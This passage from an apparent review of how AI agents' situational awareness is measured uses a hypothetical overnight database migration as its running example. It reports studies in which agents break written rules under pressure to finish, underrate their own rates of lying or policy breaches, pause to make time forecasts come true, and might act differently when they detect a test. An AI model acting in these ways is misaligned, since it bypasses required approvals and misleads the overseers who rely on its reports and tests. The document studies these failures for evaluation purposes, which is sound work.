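- Inputs: 40,000 records missing, 5,000 arriving per hour.
- What the company wants: to open at eight.
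- Assumption: the missing records belong to inactive customers.

The tester can check the first line against the servers and the third against the database. The second line is perhaps the most useful, because the servers' logs would never contain that information. Here that line leaves out the company's other goal, that no customer loses data. An operator who saw this at two would have some warning of the early switch at four.

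The best test of such records is the simulated business in Deb and Krishnan's *STOCKTAKE* (2026). An agent manages an importer's stock for 26 weeks while hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, come and go. It sees only noisy signs of them, such as longer waits for a berth. Each week it must write down its reasons before it can place an order, and a second model lists the problems mentioned in those reasons. Deb and Krishnan then compare the list with the simulation's true state.

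The four tested models mentioned 84–88% of the hidden problems, usually in the week the problems began. But their results differed widely. On a scale where 0 is the cost of a simple ordering rule that ignores the warning signs and 1 is the cost of a near-ideal statistical strategy with the same information as the models, their averages ranged from −0.23 to 0.62. Two models did worse than the simple rule even though they correctly named most of the problems.

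Deb and Krishnan conclude that the agents acquire knowledge but fail to act on it. In one of their examples, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly recorded that the port was congested. A few weeks later, with nothing left in stock, it declined to order more because it had 104 units on the way, although those units were stuck behind the same congestion. Deb and Krishnan count this as a failure to act, but on Endsley's levels it looks more like a failure of comprehension. Naming a problem is a fairly low standard for understanding it, and the agent hadn't worked out what the congestion meant for the stock.

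The detection rate also doesn't penalise false alarms, so an agent that listed every possible problem every week would score 100%. Deb and Krishnan acknowledge that the rate can be too low, because a model may keep track of something it never mentions. Since every run required written reasons, the experiment can't show whether writing them changed what the agents ordered.

Agents can also lose track of a situation they have described correctly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a model can write a correct procedure for solving a problem but fail to follow it when asked to solve the problem. Telling the model to write down the value of each variable as it goes helps only somewhat. A better remedy, according to the survey, is to have an ordinary program run the procedure. In the migration, a script could count the missing records. The tester would then need to check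 whether the agent uses the script at the right moments, which is easier than checking what it remembers.

### A rule that the agent reads and breaks

Suppose the company's written procedure forbids switching live traffic until an engineer has approved the comparison of the records. At two o'clock a tester asks a copy of the agent what the procedure requires, and the copy answers correctly. The agent would get full marks on this probe even if the original switched traffic without approval at four o'clock.

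*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that this happens often when a rule stands in the way of finishing a task. The study tested 12 openly available models in seven invented organisations, using 97 scenarios where the agent could complete the task only by breaking a rule. In one scenario, a payment needed two signatures but had only one. Nobody was available to approve an exception, so the right course was to do part of the job, stop and report back.

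When the rule was in an internal document, agents broke it in 32.2% of runs. The rate rose to 43.6% when the researchers told them to finish the task and sent them back to work whenever they stopped early. In 98.3% of the violations under this pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. An AI judge examined 98 of these violations and found that the agent had written the rule down beforehand in 87 of them. All 98 were cases where the agent had complied without the pressure, so the proportion might differ for violations in general.

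Checking whether a rule appeared on the agent's screen, much like tracking a person's eyes, shows only exposure. The agents' written notes suggest that most of them also understood the rule. When they gave a reason for overriding it, they usually cited the user's goal. They had chosen to put that goal first, but a tester who saw only the violation could easily think they didn't know the rule.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the rule-breaking either. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents arranging care on behalf of patients opened the guide to obtaining consent in 76% of runs and often broke its rules anyway. Among runs that achieved the required outcomes, the first breach typically came 42% of the way through, and runs with a breach took more steps than those without.

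*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) sorts such results into four groups, according to whether the agent knew the right thing and whether it did it:

| | Waits for approval | Switches without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the rule | Aware and compliant | Knows but doesn't act on it |
| Doesn't know the rule | Right by luck | Unaware |

The two groups on the right look identical in the morning but need different remedies. Showing the rule to an agent that is unaware of it might work, but an agent that already knows the rule needs a stronger reason to comply or must be blocked from switching traffic.

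The same paper takes the share of runs where the agent knows the right action but doesn't take it, and subtracts the share where it acts correctly by luck. For tasks that required an outside tool, this difference was 42.6 percentage points for one version of the model Qwen3 and only 2.0 for a version that reasons at length before answering. The improvement is probably real, but a small difference doesn't always mean that knowledge and action agree. If 20% of runs fell into each group, the difference would be zero even though knowledge and action disagreed in 40% of runs. It is better to report the shares for all four combinations of knowledge and action.

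Agents also ignore written instructions in ordinary work. Many software projects keep a file of standing instructions for coding agents, such as how to name files. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) wrote programs to check 2,053 such instructions against changes agents made in real projects. Agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions, never followed 37.3%, and followed the other 8.3% some of the time.

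Part of this split arises because half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant changes to check. But among instructions with at least five relevant changes, 86% were still followed either every time or never. If agents followed every instruction with the same 60% probability each time, that figure would be below 9% (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.09). An operator who has seen an agent obey three rules has therefore learned little about whether it will obey a fourth.

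The individual results are less certain. The researchers inspected 94 of their checking programs and found that only 67 tested the instruction correctly. Some instructions, such as "run the linter" (a tool that looks for common coding errors), leave no trace in the finished work, so the study could not include them. The study also can't show that an agent followed an instruction because it had read it. An agent may name files in the project's usual style because all the other files are named that way.

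### Changing one cue

A tester can find out whether a cue makes a difference by changing only that cue. *SWE-Shift* (2026) does this with coding agents. The researchers save an agent's state partway through a task, then continue from that point twice, once as before and once with a relevant update, such as a changed requirement. Some updates arrive as messages, and others appear only as differences in the files. The file differences are the harder test of Level 1, because the agent has to notice the change without being told.

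In the migration, the tester could restart copies from two o'clock, half with the approval rule in the written procedure and half without it. The effect of the rule is

effect = share that switch early without the rule − share that switch early with it.

Suppose 14 of 20 copies switch early without the rule and 6 of 20 with it. The effect is 40 percentage points, with a standard error of about 14, so the agent is probably using the rule. If 12 copies with the rule switched early instead of 6, the effect would be only 10 points, which could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, the tester would need about 350 copies with the rule and 350 without it.

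In a large experiment of this type, Lee and colleagues gave agents the same rule in two places. Agents broke it in 4.7% of runs when the user stated it in the task instructions and in 32.2% when it was in an internal document. For one model, gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 12.9% and 64.9%. So whether an agent follows a rule depends partly on who seems to be giving it. The company would do well to put its approval rule in the operator's instructions, although even there, agents in the experiment broke the rule in 8.5% of runs when under pressure to finish.

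Adding a rule also adds words, so an agent's behaviour may change for a reason other than the rule itself. Lee and colleagues faced a similar problem when they sent agents a message instructing them to continue working. In a control condition, they sent only the message's opening label. Violations hardly changed, so the full message's effect probably came from the instruction. For the migration, the tester could replace the approval rule with an irrelevant rule of the same length.

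An unchanged decision is also ambiguous. If the record count appears in three logs and the tester alters one, the agent may rely on the other two. Or the agent may have been going to wait for approval whatever the count was. The tester therefore has to choose a cue that ought to change what a well-informed agent does. Even then, a changed decision shows only that the cue had an effect, not why. An agent might hold off because it understands that customers could lose data, or because the word "forbidden" makes it cautious about everything.

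### Reading the model's internal states

Researchers can examine the numbers a model computes as it works instead of relying on what the agent writes or does. An attribution map scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to an output. It might show that the line about the stall strongly influenced the agent's next command. This is a rough measure of perception, but it doesn't show how the model interpreted the line.

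Concept tests are meant to measure comprehension. Researchers collect examples with and without a concept, such as "deadline at risk", and look for a pattern in the model's internal numbers that distinguishes the two sets. They can then check whether strengthening the pattern changes the model's output.

A trained probe, which has nothing to do with the questions that testers put to people, is a small program that learns to read one fact from those numbers. If *h* is the list of numbers at some point in the model, a simple probe estimates the probability that the fact is true as

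*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where the probe learns the weights *w* and the constant *b* from examples with known answers, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1.

Sobotka and colleagues used probes like this on three models playing games with hidden information. In one game, a model had to infer an opponent's strategy from its past moves. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers to direct questions in four cases out of five. The exception was a word-guessing game, which required a different kind of probe. So an agent's answers can understate what it has encoded.

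A probe may compute the answer itself from raw information that passes through the model. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained equally simple predictors on the information in the prompt. These did nearly as well as the probes at estimating the opponent's strategy, a task close to counting its past moves. They did little better than chance on two harder questions, which suggests that the model had inferred those answers.

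The models made poor use of this information. They would have done better in about 95% of games by playing the best response to the belief the probes read. When the researchers altered the models' internal numbers to represent a different belief, the moves changed only slightly.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, found something similar in four small models that could use a calculator or a search engine. They counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. On arithmetic, the models' decisions about whether to use the calculator were wrong by this standard in 26.5% to 54.0% of cases. Probes could often detect from a model's internal numbers both whether it needed a tool and whether it was about to use one. Most errors arose in the step from the first signal to the second.

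Cheng and colleagues also found that the two probes read nearly perpendicular directions in the last stages of the model, which they treat as a sign that the model's actions have diverged from its knowledge. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the model could still convert one into the other through a computation that neither probe detects. Changing the model's internal numbers and observing what it does, as Sobotka and colleagues did, is a more direct test.

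A company would struggle to use these methods on its own agent. Training a probe to detect a failed comparison would take many rehearsals, some where the comparison failed and some where it passed. It also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which developers of closed models don't normally give their customers. Changing a cue requires neither. If copies of the agent switch traffic equally often whether the comparison has passed or failed, the company knows that the result isn't guiding the decision, even if a probe could detect the result inside the model.

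## How an agent's projections are measured

The migration agent may correctly assess the situation at two o'clock in the rehearsal, when 40,000 records are still missing, but wrongly predict what will happen during the rest of the night. It can make four kinds of forecast, and a tester has to check each against something different.

| What the agent forecasts | Example | What the tester compares it with |
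|---|---|---|
| The next state of its environment | Restarting the copy will resume it where it stopped | What the server does after the restart |
| Its own next actions | It will wait for approval before switching traffic | What resumed copies of the agent do |
| Whether and when it will succeed | There is an 80% chance that all the records will arrive by eight | The finished database and the clock |
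| How people will respond | The operator will approve the switch within ten minutes | What the operator does |

An agent can be good at one of these and poor at another. For example, it might correctly predict what every command will return but not that it will abandon the copy an hour later.

### Depth, breadth and revision frequency

Lou and colleagues suggest describing an agent's projections by their depth (how far ahead it looks), breadth (how many alternative futures it considers) and revision frequency (how often it updates them). They don't give rules for counting any of the three. Researchers can measure all three from a log if the agent must record its forecasts at fixed times, say every half hour, as a list of possible futures with probabilities that add up to 100%.

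Depth is the time between the entry and the latest event it forecasts. If the latest event forecast in a two o'clock entry is the traffic switch at four, the entry's depth is two hours. If it also forecasts how many customers will be unable to log in at eight, its depth is six hours. The tester should count only claims that someone could check. Otherwise, a vague remark that the business will open as usual would count as a six-hour forecast.

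The simplest measure of breadth is the number of futures on the list, but an agent could pad the list with futures it considers almost impossible. A better measure gives less weight to unlikely futures:

breadth = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … ),

where each *p* is the probability of one future. An agent that gives 70% to waiting, 20% to switching early and 10% to going back to the old server has a breadth of about 1.9. If it gives them 98%, 1% and 1%, its breadth is about 1.04, because it is really considering only one future. The tester also has to decide beforehand which futures count as different. Switching at four and switching at ten past four are probably the same future for the company.

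To measure revision frequency, the tester can count how many times per hour a probability moves by at least ten percentage points. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) has a model working on a coding task estimate its chance of success after every tool call (each time it runs a command or uses another program), which would produce a suitable log. Some of the movement will be noise. If several copies of the model restarted from the same moment give answers between 50% and 70%, a ten-point change between consecutive entries means very little.

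Frequent revision could mean that the agent is learning from new information or that it overreacts to it. Its forecasts over many nights can show which. If an agent's probabilities are always well calibrated given what it knows, the squared changes from its first forecast *p* to the final outcome (1 or 0) add up on average to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 for a first forecast of 30%. An agent that goes from 30% to 70%, back to 30% and up to 70% again before the event happens has a total of 3 × 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.57. A total that high on one night could be chance, but an average of 0.57 over many such nights would show that the agent overreacts.

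These counts don't measure accuracy, since an agent could look six hours ahead, consider ten possible futures and update them every minute even if all its projections were wrong.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. It improves with two separate skills, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A well-calibrated agent that gives an 80% chance of success on many nights succeeds on about 80% of them. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to nights that go well than to nights that go badly.

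Suppose an agent forecasts its success in 20 rehearsals. In ten, it forecasts an 80% chance of success and succeeds six times. In the other ten, it forecasts a 30% chance and succeeds three times. Its calibration error is the average gap between the forecast probability and the actual success rate. The gap is 20 percentage points for the first ten rehearsals and zero for the rest, so the calibration error is 10 percentage points.

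Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Pairing each success with each failure here gives 9 × 11 = 99 pairs. The success had the higher forecast in 42 pairs and the forecasts tied in 45, so the AUROC is (42 + 22.5)/99, or about 0.65.

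| Forecaster | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent (80% or 30%) | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.245 |
| Always the average success rate (45%) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.248 |
| The agent, with 80% corrected to 60% | 0 | 0.65 | 0.225 |

A forecaster who always gives the average success rate has no calibration error but can't tell when success is more or less likely. A low calibration error is therefore weak evidence of projection unless the agent also discriminates, giving higher probabilities to successes than to failures. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor discrimination. If a tester knows that success happens 60% of the time when the agent forecasts 80%, the tester can correct the forecasts without changing the agent.

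For a quantity such as the finishing time, the agent can give a range. Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the true value. If the agent is 80% sure of each range, coverage should be about 80%. If only five out of ten ranges contain the true value, they are probably too narrow, since a well-calibrated agent would do that badly only about 3% of the time.

An agent could get perfect coverage by always answering "between midnight and noon", so the tester also has to consider the range's width. One common score for an 80% range is its width plus ten times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. Lower scores are better. If the last records arrive at ten, a range from six to nine scores 3 + 10 × 1 = 13, while a range from seven to eleven scores 4.

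### What the environment will do next

The agent writes what it expects to see and then acts, and a judge compares the forecast with the result. The judge needs strict rules, because otherwise an agent could do well by predicting many things at once. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), an AI judge marks a forecast wrong if it adds events that didn't happen. For example, if the action was only to go to a container, a forecast that also describes opening it and lists the contents is wrong.

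Agents also make such forecasts unprompted in their reasoning. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) measures the share of correct forecasts in a model's reasoning on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Training the model to simulate environments raised this share from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one case, the trained model predicted that an email server would reject unknown recipients before consulting the routing settings, so it changed a different setting. The measure leaves out steps where the model made no explicit forecast, so a model that forecasts only easy things would score well. Testers should also report how often the agent makes a forecast.

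Some agents imagine the result of each possible action before they choose one, and accurate forecasts should lead to better choices. In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) tested whether the imagined results help. They used ALFWorld, a text game about finding, cleaning, heating and placing household objects. At each of 1,590 decisions, a model rated four possible actions, and a planning program identified the best one. The researchers changed only the note that accompanied each action.

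| Note beside each action | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| The model's own forecast of the result | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| The true result | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| The true result with success and failure swapped | 57.9% | 77.8% | 75.5% |

The percentages show how often the model chose the best action. The models used the notes, since true results improved their choices and reversed results worsened them, but their own forecasts made almost no difference. Whether the action would work at all was the most important part of a forecast. Llama wrongly forecast success for 86% of the actions that failed. The failures that the two larger models correctly forecast were mostly in actions they had already ranked last, so these forecasts added no new information.

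The result was different over whole games. Qwen completed 81.3% of 134 games when it rated the actions without notes, 90.3% with its own forecasts and 88.8% with the true results. Yet about two thirds of the objects it looked for in its forecasts were not there. A note that only repeated what the agent had last seen in each place produced two thirds of the gain. Chen and Chen conclude that the forecasts help mainly by restating what the agent already believes when it has to choose.

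Better performance from thinking ahead therefore doesn't show that an agent can foresee anything, so a tester has to score the forecasts themselves. The experiment looked only one step ahead, and all three models are much smaller than the strongest current ones, which probably forecast household events better. But the method would work with any agent. In the migration, a tester could give some copies of the agent its own forecast of what a restart would do, give other copies the true result, and see whether their choices differ.

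### What an agent says it will do and what its copies do

When an agent writes that it will wait for approval, it may be describing a plan, making a promise or forecasting its own behaviour. To test the statement as a forecast, a tester can restart two sets of copies of the agent from the same moment. The tester asks one set for the probability that the agent will switch traffic early and lets the other set continue without being asked. If the first set answers 10% on average and 14 of 20 copies in the second set switch early, the forecast is wrong by about 60 percentage points. The sets have to be separate because the question could change what an agent does, either by reminding it of a risk or because it might wait to be consistent with its answer.

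The closest published experiment to this is part of Introspect-Bench, a set of tests in *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models two-option ethical dilemmas and ran each dilemma ten times, letting the model reason first, to estimate how often it chose each option. They then asked the model to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers to the same dilemmas were, so it had some information about its eventual choice before it reasoned. On average, the models tested, which included GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Flash, also predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it.

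Blandfort and Pawar (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how often 12 versions of AI models showed behaviours such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, lying under pressure or breaking a company's policy in different situations. They then asked each model to predict its own rates, and calculated how well the predictions tracked the measured rates from one situation to another.

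| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
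| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. When models had only a description to go on, they gave rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not do detectably better than smaller models at describing themselves, although the margin of error was too wide to rule out a small improvement. These are recent models, so the result probably applies fairly well to the strongest current ones.

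The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they asked about different things. Naphade's team asked about a model's answer to one prompt, which the model could read, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model's response to a single prompt may be represented in its computation as it reads that prompt, but that its rate across many situations is not represented anywhere at one time. If they are right, a copy of the migration agent at 3:55 may have some idea of whether it is about to switch traffic. The agent's answer at midnight about what it generally does under time pressure would be much less informative. A company that can't run copies would learn more from records of how similar agents have behaved than from asking its own agent.

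### Whether it will succeed

An agent's confidence in its own success helps an operator decide which jobs to watch, but agents are often far too confident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents for their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted 77% but succeeded only 22% of the time. If an agent with that success rate answered 77% every time, its average Brier score would be about 0.47, much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

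Forecasts made before the task tended to distinguish successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, even though the agent knew less then. The difference was not always statistically significant. Perhaps finished work convinces an agent for the same reason that sensible-looking steps convince people. Telling the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration, so a tester could ask the migration agent to find missing records instead of asking whether the copy is complete.

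In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) asked an agent to forecast at every step whether it would eventually succeed. For a long task, this is a better question than whether each step is correct, because a task can succeed by many routes and a reasonable step can still lead to failure. The agent, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, completed about 20% of its ALFWorld games, but its average stated confidence was 47.5%. In one check, it gave exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 games.

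Step-by-step forecasts are easy to score too generously. A game that has gone on for 40 steps is probably going badly, so an agent could discriminate well just by lowering its confidence as time passes. In recorded games from ALFWorld and two other environments, a simple formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86. Hathidara therefore also looked at the first three steps alone and compared successful and failed attempts at the same game. A tester of the migration agent should do the same, because a forecast that falls every hour on every night may reflect only how much time has passed.

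### What results it will get, and when

Research agents often have to forecast a number, such as the score their next program will achieve. In *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026), an agent built on the model GLM-4.7 wrote programs to find recurring patterns in DNA. Before writing each one, it had to predict a range for the program's score. Smith ran several versions of the agent to find out which parts of its procedure mattered. In the five versions that kept the prediction step, the actual score fell within the predicted range 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the version.

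The agent gave a low and a high value without stating how sure it was, so those figures alone don't show that the ranges were too narrow. Coverage of 61% would be fine if the agent meant a 60% range. The direction of the misses is more informative. In four of the five versions, most of the results outside the range fell below it, so the agent expected better results than it got. Coverage also never improved over a run, even though the agent could see its past predictions and results. It was lowest in the version that left out a written comparison of each prediction with its result, so the comparison may have helped. But a version that made no predictions did no worse than the full procedure. These results come from one model and one kind of task, and a stronger model might learn more from its mistakes.

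The most quoted result on time estimates comes from *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), which found that models' estimates of how long multi-step work would take were wrong by a factor of 5 to 10. That range fits GPT-5 fairly well. The model finished six small projects, such as building a web page, in 41 to 75 seconds each, and overestimated the time for five of them by a factor of 6 to 10 and for the sixth by a factor of 26. GPT-4o's errors were less consistent. It overestimated two very short jobs by factors of 11 and 15, but was within a factor of 2.5 on the four that took about ten minutes. These twelve estimates, from two models that are now old, are weak evidence for a general figure.

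Newer agents make better projections. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents to forecast how long they would take on 222 tasks, including coding, office work and research. The researchers then timed each agent on the same tasks in separate runs with no time limit.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error factor | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
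| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 2.6 | 1.3 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 2.9 | 1.4 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 3.8 | about 3 times |

The typical error factor counts overestimates and underestimates equally, so forecasting 30 minutes for a ten-minute task is as bad as forecasting ten minutes for a 30-minute one. If the migration agent expects to spend an hour checking the records, an error of 2.6 means the check takes either 23 minutes or more than two and a half hours. The operator could correct much of Sol's error by dividing its forecasts by three, because Sol overestimates short and long tasks by roughly the same factor. That wouldn't help much with Fable or Astra, whose errors are mostly scatter. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are close to the strongest public models, so these results are the best available guide to how well current agents can forecast how long tasks take.

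Agents seem to err in the opposite direction when they predict their own effort. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that all the models tested underestimated how many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) they would use on coding tasks. So a company that converts an agent's time forecast into a cost forecast can't assume that the errors will be similar.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko collected the forecasts and the timings in separate runs. This matters because an agent that knows its own forecast could make it come true by waiting until the predicted time to finish, and so look better at forecasting than it is. When the researchers asked agents to work for a set time, Astra finished within 5% of that time in 63% of runs. But in 14 of the 158 runs whose records they could classify, it appeared to finish early and then paused until the time was up.

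### How people will respond

The migration agent may also have to predict what the operator will do. If the operator has said, "I'll check at three", the agent could rely on that statement or on what the operator did the last few times they said it.

In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how AI models combine these two kinds of evidence. They used records of 42 people who each played a six-round game with five AI agents. In each round, the player could talk to the agent and then chose to cooperate or defect. Defecting against a cooperative partner earned the most points, so players had a reason to promise cooperation and then defect. Eight open models predicted each choice. They had 9 to 36 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Gemma, Seed-OSS, GLM, Ministral and Olmo families.

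When a player had said what they would do, the models predicted the player's choice correctly 73% of the time using only the player's earlier choices in the same game, and 74% when they also saw what was said before the choice. Overall accuracy barely changed because it rose from 76% to 95% when players kept their word but fell from 65% to 17% when they broke it. The models had largely stopped using the earlier choices and relied on what people said instead.

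When players announced a choice they had not yet made in that game, they followed through 40% of the time. The models predicted a 13% chance of this without the conversation and a 69% chance with it. The two errors were nearly equal in size, but the first came from giving too much weight to past behaviour and the second from giving too much weight to what players said. The models also did not predict how differently people treated the agents. Players cooperated in 70.6% of rounds with an agent designed to be agreeable and in 54.5% with one designed to be extraverted, but the models predicted 64.5% and 63.1%.

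An operator has little reason to deceive the agent, so an operator's statements should be more reliable than a player's. But operators sometimes forget, get called away or fall asleep. The strongest current models might be better at weighing what people say against what they do than these eight models, which also had to answer without reasoning first. Showing this would require separate scores for statements people kept and statements they broke, because overall accuracy would hide failures on the broken ones.

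Another approach ignores what people say and looks for routines in what they do. In Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, a language model writes several short programs that could explain a person's actions so far. The method, called ROTE, then gives each program a weight proportional to

prior weight × the product of the probabilities it gave to the observed actions.

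Suppose one program predicts that the operator checks the screen every hour, and another predicts a check only when an alarm sounds. They start with equal weight, and each gives the operator a 10% chance of breaking the routine each hour. With no alarm all night, the operator checks at one and two but not at three. The probability of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 under the hourly program and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 under the alarm program, so the hourly program now has 90% of the weight. The predicted chance of a check at four is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

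Jha and colleagues found that ROTE was up to 50% more accurate than other methods in a simple grid world and a simulated household. In the grid world, it predicted people's actions about as well as other people did. A small coding model generated the programs, so the result doesn't depend on a very strong one. The approach should work best for routines such as hourly checks. It would have much less data for predicting whether the operator would open late or lose records, since the operator may never have faced that choice before.

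### Training agents to forecast better

Most of these agents had no specific training in forecasting, so they may have failed only because they were never rewarded for accurate forecasts. Hathidara tested this by training the ALFWorld agent with a reward based on the Brier score. After each game, every forecast from that game earned more reward the closer it was to the final result.

Across four versions of the training, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. Failed games last longer, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful games. Answering 5.7% at every step would give almost no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.054, about as good as the trained agents' scores.

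The first three steps give better evidence of foresight. Over those steps, the agents' scores improved from 0.229 before training to between 0.137 and 0.157 after it, better than the 0.161 that always giving the average success rate would score. Their AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The gain is real but modest, and it came mainly from recognising earlier which games the agent would fail. The agent did not detectably improve at telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same game, though in TextWorld, another text game, it did during the first few steps. A company would want both skills, since recognising likely failures helps it decide which migrations to give the agent, and telling good attempts from bad ones helps the operator decide when to step in.

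Hathidara also trained a model with 14 billion parameters and found a smaller gain. It is still unclear whether such training would help the strongest current models. They may start with better forecasts, which would leave less room for improvement, but they could also be better at learning from the reward.

Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to predict their own behaviour, using records of what the models had done. The models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour they had trained on, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they used to behave. The improvement didn't carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour. A company that trained its agent this way would have to measure the agent's behaviour again after the training and after each update.

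Rewarding accurate forecasts can also change what an agent tries to do. The expected Brier score depends on both the forecaster's error and the agent's unpredictability. An operator can only reduce the error, but an agent can also make its own behaviour more predictable. That would be welcome if the agent always waited for approval before switching traffic, but it could also get a perfect score by predicting failure and then deliberately failing. Hathidara's agents had a separate reward for winning, and their success rate stayed at about 19% to 20%, so they don't seem to have done this. A company that trains its agent to forecast should also track how many migrations succeed.

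## Whether a model knows what it is and when it is being tested

Testers can use resumed copies to predict what the original agent will do only if agents make the same decisions in a rehearsal as in the real migration. An agent that can tell a rehearsal from the real migration might wait for approval when it thinks testers are watching, or might switch traffic early when it thinks the customers aren't real. Testers therefore also have to consider situational awareness in the AI safety sense, which means a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances.

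### The Situational Awareness Dataset

The best-known test of this ability is the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024. It has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories, covering three aspects of situational awareness.

| Aspect | Sample task | What the model needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | Say which plan for persuading someone it could carry out: writing thoughtful replies, or relying on charm and beauty | It has no body |
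| Inference | Read a text and say whether its answer would probably feed into an evaluation of its capabilities | What evaluations look like |
| Action | Follow instructions that differ depending on which model is reading them | Which model it is, and that this decides what to do |

The best model in the early results scored 54%. Guessing would score 27.4%, and the researchers estimated that a very good result would be 90.7%, so the model was about 42% of the way from guessing to a very good result. The models tested are now several generations old, and more recent evidence comes from tests that reuse or extend parts of SAD.

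### What AwarenessBench counts as situational awareness

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 14,381 items covering 15 mental functions. It counts four of these as situational awareness: working out causes and effects in a passage, recognising misuse, planning (for example, how to rearrange blocks), and stage judgement (telling whether the model is in training, in a test or in real use).

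Only stage judgement, which comes from SAD, measures situational awareness in the sense of self-knowledge. The other three components, which make up three quarters of the situational awareness score, are closer to what human factors researchers mean by the term. Most questions about what the model is come under a separate heading, self-awareness. A company that wanted to know whether its agent could recognise when it was being tested would therefore need the stage judgement score by itself.

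Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score, 66.1 out of 100. On a smaller set of questions that 36 people also answered, the best model scored 66.8 and a group of engineers averaged 66.7. The median model beat people on only one function, stage judgement, perhaps because models are trained on many test questions and most people have never had to recognise one written for an AI.

People scored far higher than the median model on self-awareness, but this comparison covers only two of the four self-awareness functions because the other two didn't make sense for people. For one of the two, recognising one's own writing, the researchers set the human score at 100% after a pilot. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so current models may do better.

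### Asking, reading and looking inside

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test. The most direct way to measure it is to ask the model whether an interaction is a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each. A transcript's score was the share of a model's answers that called it an evaluation. The AUROC, which measures how well these scores separate the two kinds of transcript, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Guessing would give 0.5. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model did best.

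The wording of the question strongly affects a model's answer. GPT-5.4 almost never classified transcripts from two sets of realistic work tasks as evaluations when asked about the motivation behind them, but usually did when asked about their origin. Both answers are defensible, since a benchmark can contain useful work. Using the same five questions for every model also lowered some models' AUROC by up to 0.08.

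Writing style may also affect a model's judgment of whether a transcript comes from a test or real use. When six models judged transcripts of one another's real work, all six found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. A company should therefore compare rehearsals with real nights run by the same agent, because otherwise it may be measuring differences in how models write.

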